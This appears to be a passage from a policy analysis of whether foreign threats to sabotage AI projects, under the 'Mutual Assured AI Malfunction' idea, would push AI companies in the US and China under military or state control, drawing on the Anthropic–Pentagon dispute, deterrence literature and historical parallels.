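Armed forces also become involved in AI because they want to use it. Fortune (2026) reports a plea to treat data centres as an essential part of the Pentagon's arsenal, on the grounds that the country with the best data centres will have a decisive advantage in war. That would be a reason for the Pentagon to buy and build more computing power even if nobody threatened a data centre.

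In October 2025, months before Iran's first attack, the US Air Force invited companies to lease unused land at five bases for AI data centres. The offer was part of a government effort to find land for new data centres. The companies' sites would be behind a military fence, which could put the Air Force in charge of guarding them. Someone who later counted data centres on military land could easily mistake these for a response to the war.

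China's military is linked to the country's AI industry through military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between the military and civilian organisations. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) describes this as part of a state-directed programme that had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. These links predate Stokes's proposals by years, so finding Chinese officers in a data centre today would not show that they were there because of his report.

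Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company had agreed to a contract with the department worth up to $200 million in 2025. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to put government orders first.

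On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Iran's drones hit the Amazon sites two days later, so those attacks can't have caused the dispute. Competition with China may still have contributed, since Pentagon officials often cite it as a reason to adopt AI quickly.

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic build a version of Claude without its restrictions, the Pentagon would have begun to direct the company's work. Instead, the government tried to punish Anthropic by no longer buying from it, which gave officials less say over what the company built. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the label. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. By then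 the Pentagon had another supplier, OpenAI, which had reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order.

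## Whether threats would move AI programmes under military control

No government has publicly threatened to wreck a rival's AI laboratory unless the research there stops. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that such threats may soon become normal between major powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They call the standoff they expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that many strategists credit with preventing nuclear war.

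### How deterrence by sabotage is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, might develop weapons its rivals could not match, perhaps even ones that made their nuclear forces useless. Rivals would have little reason to trust its promises of restraint, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives and abilities that states already have, and are not calling for attacks.

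They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for a rival to close.

They expect a threatened state to give up its bid for dominance but keep its AI industry. It would leave its projects visible and open to disruption, and eventually accept inspections in return for the right to inspect others. They warn against hardening AI sites in ways that rivals would see as escalation, and they reject an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that hardening projects and refusing transparency would confirm a state's belligerent intentions and could justify stronger measures against it.

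This puts a threatened government in an awkward position, because guards, secrecy and stronger buildings are what most governments would try first.

### Why a threatened state might not give way

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it isn't clear which should provoke an attack. Rivals might miss the decisive work or fail to see how dangerous it was. Sabotage could also fail, since a country can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. An attacker would also risk retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons.

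The United States might therefore refuse to concede. It could promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard for rivals to judge. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong agreement on what would provoke an attack. A company can't promise military retaliation, and it would probably want intelligence agencies to help hide its work from a foreign state. If the critics are right about how governments would react, MAIM would bring AI companies closer to the armed forces.

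Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, point out that halting a programme costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged. It might as well continue and hope. To see when this holds, suppose that finishing the project is worth V, rivals have a chance p of stopping it, and an attack does extra damage L beyond the loss of the project. If stopping voluntarily is worth 0, continuing is worth

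(1 − p)V − pL

If successful sabotage would do no extra damage (L is zero), continuing the programme is the better choice whenever sabotage might fail. If completing the programme is worth 100 (V) and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of success (p), continuing is worth 20 − 0.8L, so the threat works only if L is above 25. If soldiers took over security and cut p to 50 per cent, rivals would have to threaten extra damage of more than 100 for the threat to work. Better protection could therefore push rivals towards more violent threats.

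Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state that won't stop, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is a fair defence of MAIM, but security agencies would be obvious candidates to receive the protective spending that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

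Secrecy is another difficulty. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects both sides to respond with intense secrecy and counter-espionage, and perhaps with false information that understates their progress. Counting chips and data centres may not reveal how far a rival has got. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it.

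### Reasons to expect military control

Companies are badly placed to defend themselves against a foreign state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. It argues that the market gives companies too little reason to prevent this. A company has no commercial reason to spend more on preventing a theft than the theft would cost it, even if the country would lose ten times as much. The report also argues that defence would fail without a team actively working against foreign intelligence services, which is a job for the state.

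Secrecy also favours people the state has vetted. According to Harris and Harris, a large fraction of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Security officers who excluded many of them would change what the laboratories could build. But the military doesn't have to do the vetting. Harris and Harris also say that official security clearances take far too long, and that good private firms could check people faster and more thoroughly.

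Once an agency has staff and money for protecting AI, its leaders have a reason to say the danger continues. Outsiders would struggle to contradict them because the evidence would be secret. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have fought to keep businesses they acquired for other purposes, and an American or Chinese agency might similarly defend its new role. This is only an analogy, since there is no AI protection force yet to study.

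### Reasons to expect companies to stay in civilian hands

Advanced AI costs more than most governments would want to pay. Harris and Harris report that the biggest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it related to AI. This was almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary spending. The whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in 2025 prices. Private investors fund AI because they expect a return, and would stop if the armed forces took the profits.

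The same computers also serve ordinary customers. An enrichment plant has few uses outside nuclear energy and weapons, but a data centre can train an advanced model one month and run a bank's software the next. If a general took charge of the data centre, he would have to keep serving the bank or answer for the disruption to its payments. The work may also be spread over sites in several countries, and other companies may own some of those sites. An army can put air defences around a few sites, but probably not all of them.

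AI researchers who disliked working under military officers could resign, and competitors would hire them. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, could jail a physicist who complained. The US government could restrict what former employees reveal, but it would find it much harder to make them stay.

Civilian officials would also compete for control of AI programmes. Bills in Congress to create a regulator in the Commerce Department would give that department a reason to resist a Pentagon takeover. Others oppose government control of any kind, as Adam Thierer does in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

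Even public ownership might have nothing to do with foreign threats or the military. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a dangerous technology in the hands of a few very rich men. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reports another possible route to public ownership. If the Treasury held shares in an AI company, military officers would have no more say in its research than before.

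### Control without a change of owner

The idea of "soft nationalisation" is that Washington will gradually gain control of AI companies without buying them, using whichever powers seem sufficient at the time. It might start by requiring reports on new models, then station officials in the laboratories and restrict foreign customers. Later it could require approval for the largest training projects or appoint some of a company's directors. Officials would then make many of the company's most important decisions.

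A gradual move to military control seems more likely than a single takeover, because each step is easier to take and to defend in court. There are already signs of informal bargaining. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, that members of Congress criticised its approach as ad hoc, and that technology companies were offering ideas to keep their federal contracts. Companies that bargain over safety measures still have some independence, though fear of losing a contract may lead them to agree to more than the law requires.

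Soft nationalisation can be civilian. A Commerce Department official who could veto a training project, for example, would share in directing the work, which is the third of the four levels of control. Whether the military gained control would depend heavily on which department got each new power, and a foreign threat would strengthen the claims of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to those powers.

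Proposals for a state-run AI project would give the military less control than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project for artificial general intelligence. Harris and Harris spent a year examining how it could work and concluded that if one department owned it, that would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which is civilian but makes American nuclear weapons. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, thought the government would run the project badly from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose a partnership in which AI companies do the technical work and investors profit from any models that are safe to sell, while officials supervise security and the chain of command.

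Under that plan, the intelligence agencies would do much of the work of vetting staff and countering spies, but the armed forces would not own the project and might not direct it. The plan still involves coercion, because Harris and Harris also want the project to disrupt China's AI efforts. They accept that this could provoke retaliation, but argue that China is just as likely to sabotage private American laboratories. Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect a national project to look like a bid for dominance and so provoke sabotage.

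A government could also prepare for foreign advances without taking over its laboratories. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would not restrict the pace of AI progress. The armed forces might get more money for defences, but they would have less need to control AI companies. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war.

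### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

American limits on chip exports to China have created a price gap that smugglers exploit. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls, and that some sold for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. This is direct evidence of profits from evasion. But the known sellers were commercial distributors, and their sales are not evidence that Chinese security services received or protected the profits, so that part of the comparison with Iran is still an analogy.

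Military contracts for AI also exist, but under these the Pentagon pays a company. In Iran, a military organisation received the income when the Guards' construction company won a gas contract. The Pentagon may gain influence over the AI it buys, though a contract like Anthropic's gives it limited leverage over a company with many other customers. The Pentagon also wanted these contracts for its own purposes, before anyone attacked a data centre.

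China has given generous support to industries that American controls target, much as Russia compensated sanctioned firms. In 2024 it set up a third national fund for its chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Harris and Harris cite a further 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, announced in January 2025. This spending is only partial evidence that China is compensating firms for the controls, because it was subsidising chips long before the toughest ones and wants a strong AI industry anyway. Subsidies also can't immediately replace missing chips, just as they couldn't replace missing machine tools in Russia. The funds strengthen the civilian officials and state banks that distribute them.

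Both countries have emergency powers, but using them to put soldiers in charge of an AI company is hypothetical. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic showed that American officials had considered compulsion, but he wasn't responding to a foreign threat. The closest parallel is Putin's decree allowing the state to take over refineries whose owners fail to protect them from drones. A refinery can keep producing under a temporary manager, but an AI company might lose the researchers who make it valuable.

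Amazon kept control of its data centres after Iran bombarded them. This is the best test so far of whether soldiers take over a site after an attack, but it is a weak one, because the sites belonged to a foreign company and neither host government was trying to build superintelligence there. Iraq's nuclear programme is closer in ambition, but the military-industrial establishment took it over more because of missed deadlines than because of the bombing. A delayed AI project might likewise lose its independence whether or not anyone had attacked it.

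### One threat against two companies

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each threaten to disable the main project of the other country's leading AI company unless that company stops letting AI systems run their own research. Both threats are credible, but neither government has acted yet.

The American company would probably ask for help quickly. The government could warn it about particular dangers and might station air defences near its most important site, where soldiers would act as guards. The government would also want to vet the few hundred people with access to the most advanced models. The company would have good reason to agree, since it could lose both protection and contracts if it refused. So the second level of control seems likely for this one project, even if the rest of the company carried on as before.

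Directing the company's work would be a bigger step. Its investors and customers would resist, and the company could sue, as Anthropic did over Hegseth's measures. The choice between stopping the research and risking an attack would also be diplomatic, so the president would probably keep the decision in the White House. Military officers would advise on it, but they wouldn't necessarily decide what the company built. Owning the company would add little to the government's existing powers.

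The Chinese company would start under tighter control. Some of DeepSeek's staff already face travel limits. Harris and Harris describe reports that local governments told headhunters to stop approaching its employees and that would-be investors had to be screened by a provincial Communist Party committee. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese companies must assist the government at any time. A serious threat would probably lead the security services to take over more of the vetting. The Party could then tell the company what to research, and a court would be unlikely to intervene.

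This would take the Chinese company to the third level faster than the American one, but under the direction of the Party, which also commands the armed forces. The Party could put a civilian ministry in charge if it mainly wanted economic growth, or the military if it wanted a weapon. Private investment and commercial customers would give it reasons to leave the company's managers in place. The same threat could therefore produce much more state control in China without putting the military in charge.

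An actual attack could change both the pace of an AI programme and who controls it. Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of computing power, and an attack destroys half of the leader's, leaving 80 units in total. If the government then assigns nine-tenths of these to the leader, it will have 72, or 80 per cent more than before the attack. The leader might get its project back on schedule, but whoever allocated the computing power would decide which research could continue. If a military command did the allocating, it would direct the programme even though every company kept its owners.

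### What military control would do to negotiated limits

Supporters of MAIM hope that threats will lead to agreed inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could verify where AI chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres, but they argue that governments won't rush to accept such measures without a strong reason. A threat might give them that reason, but it might also lead them to put data centres under military control, where foreign inspectors are less welcome.

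Iran, for example, has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites. Officers may have a sincere reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets. Inspections of AI sites could also reveal trade secrets.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies a narrow range of security levels in which deterrence by sabotage could work. Security must be strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt each other's progress. Military custody would probably push security above that range. The rivals could compensate by admitting inspectors, but they would then depend more on cooperation than on spying.

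Officials' careers could also make a project harder to stop. In the earlier example, with a project worth 100, an 80 per cent chance of sabotage and extra damage of 50, continuing is worth −20 to the country, so it should stop. But if the officials in charge would lose budgets and promotions that they value at 25 by stopping, they would rather continue, even if they cared about the country's loss as much as their own. Moving the project to civilian owners wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because company executives would have profits and shares to protect.

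None of the national security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. The interviewees may be right, and Harris and Harris cite Russia's violation of a missile treaty as one reason for distrust. But people with these views would probably run or advise a military-led project, so an agreement would need strong support from elsewhere in the government. Harris and Harris are more open to limits that a country could verify without trusting its rival, using devices built into chips, but they say these are years away.

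Military control could also make some agreements easier to keep. A government can't promise to halt research it doesn't know about, and private companies might continue after their government had signed. An officer who could order the work to stop would solve part of that problem. A foreign government would also deal with a single command instead of several companies with different plans.

The authority to stop a project is useful only if the person who has it knows what is happening. Harris and Harris report that some AI companies filter what they tell the government, and recommend that overseers talk directly to the researchers. They also want rules, set before the technology is ready, on who can approve major decisions and when the project must halt. Iraq shows that state control of a project isn't enough, since Saddam's scientists told him only what they chose to.

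The armed forces also have experience of inspections. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and a new agency within the Pentagon organised the American side. New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Military custody can therefore coexist with intrusive inspections if political leaders insist on them. But inspectors could count missiles because they are large and hard to copy. It would be much harder to check what software a data centre ran last month, or whether someone had moved a copy of a model elsewhere.

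The effect on negotiations would probably depend on how much control the military had. If soldiers only guarded the sites, they could still let inspectors in. Officers who directed the research would have more reason to oppose both inspections and a halt, because they would have their own secrets and achievements to protect.

### What would count for or against the prediction

The prediction is that foreign threats would give the military or security services more control over AI than competition and their own demand for the technology would. To test this, researchers would need to know when officers gained each power and whether they gained the same power over companies that faced no threats.

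| Observation | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| After a specific threat, officers begin vetting staff at the threatened company but not at similar ones | Supports it, at the second level |
| A defence or intelligence agency gains a veto over training projects soon after an attack | Supports it strongly, at the third level |
| Congress moves a planned AI regulator from the Commerce Department to the Pentagon, citing sabotage | Supports it, if the regulator can direct research |
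| Officials who protect AI sites oppose a deal that would end the threat, and their budgets depend on it | Supports the claim that they defend what they have gained, though they may sincerely distrust the deal |
| Companies respond to attacks by moving work, buying insurance and adding spare capacity | Counts against it |
| A civilian department takes charge of a threatened project and uses soldiers only as guards | Supports greater state control, but counts against military direction |
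| Officers gain equal authority in countries that face no threat | Counts against threats as the cause |
| Soldiers leave and vetting returns to the company after the danger passes | Counts against lasting military control |
| A military-run project accepts regular foreign inspections | Doesn't affect the prediction, but counts against the fear that military control would prevent agreed limits |
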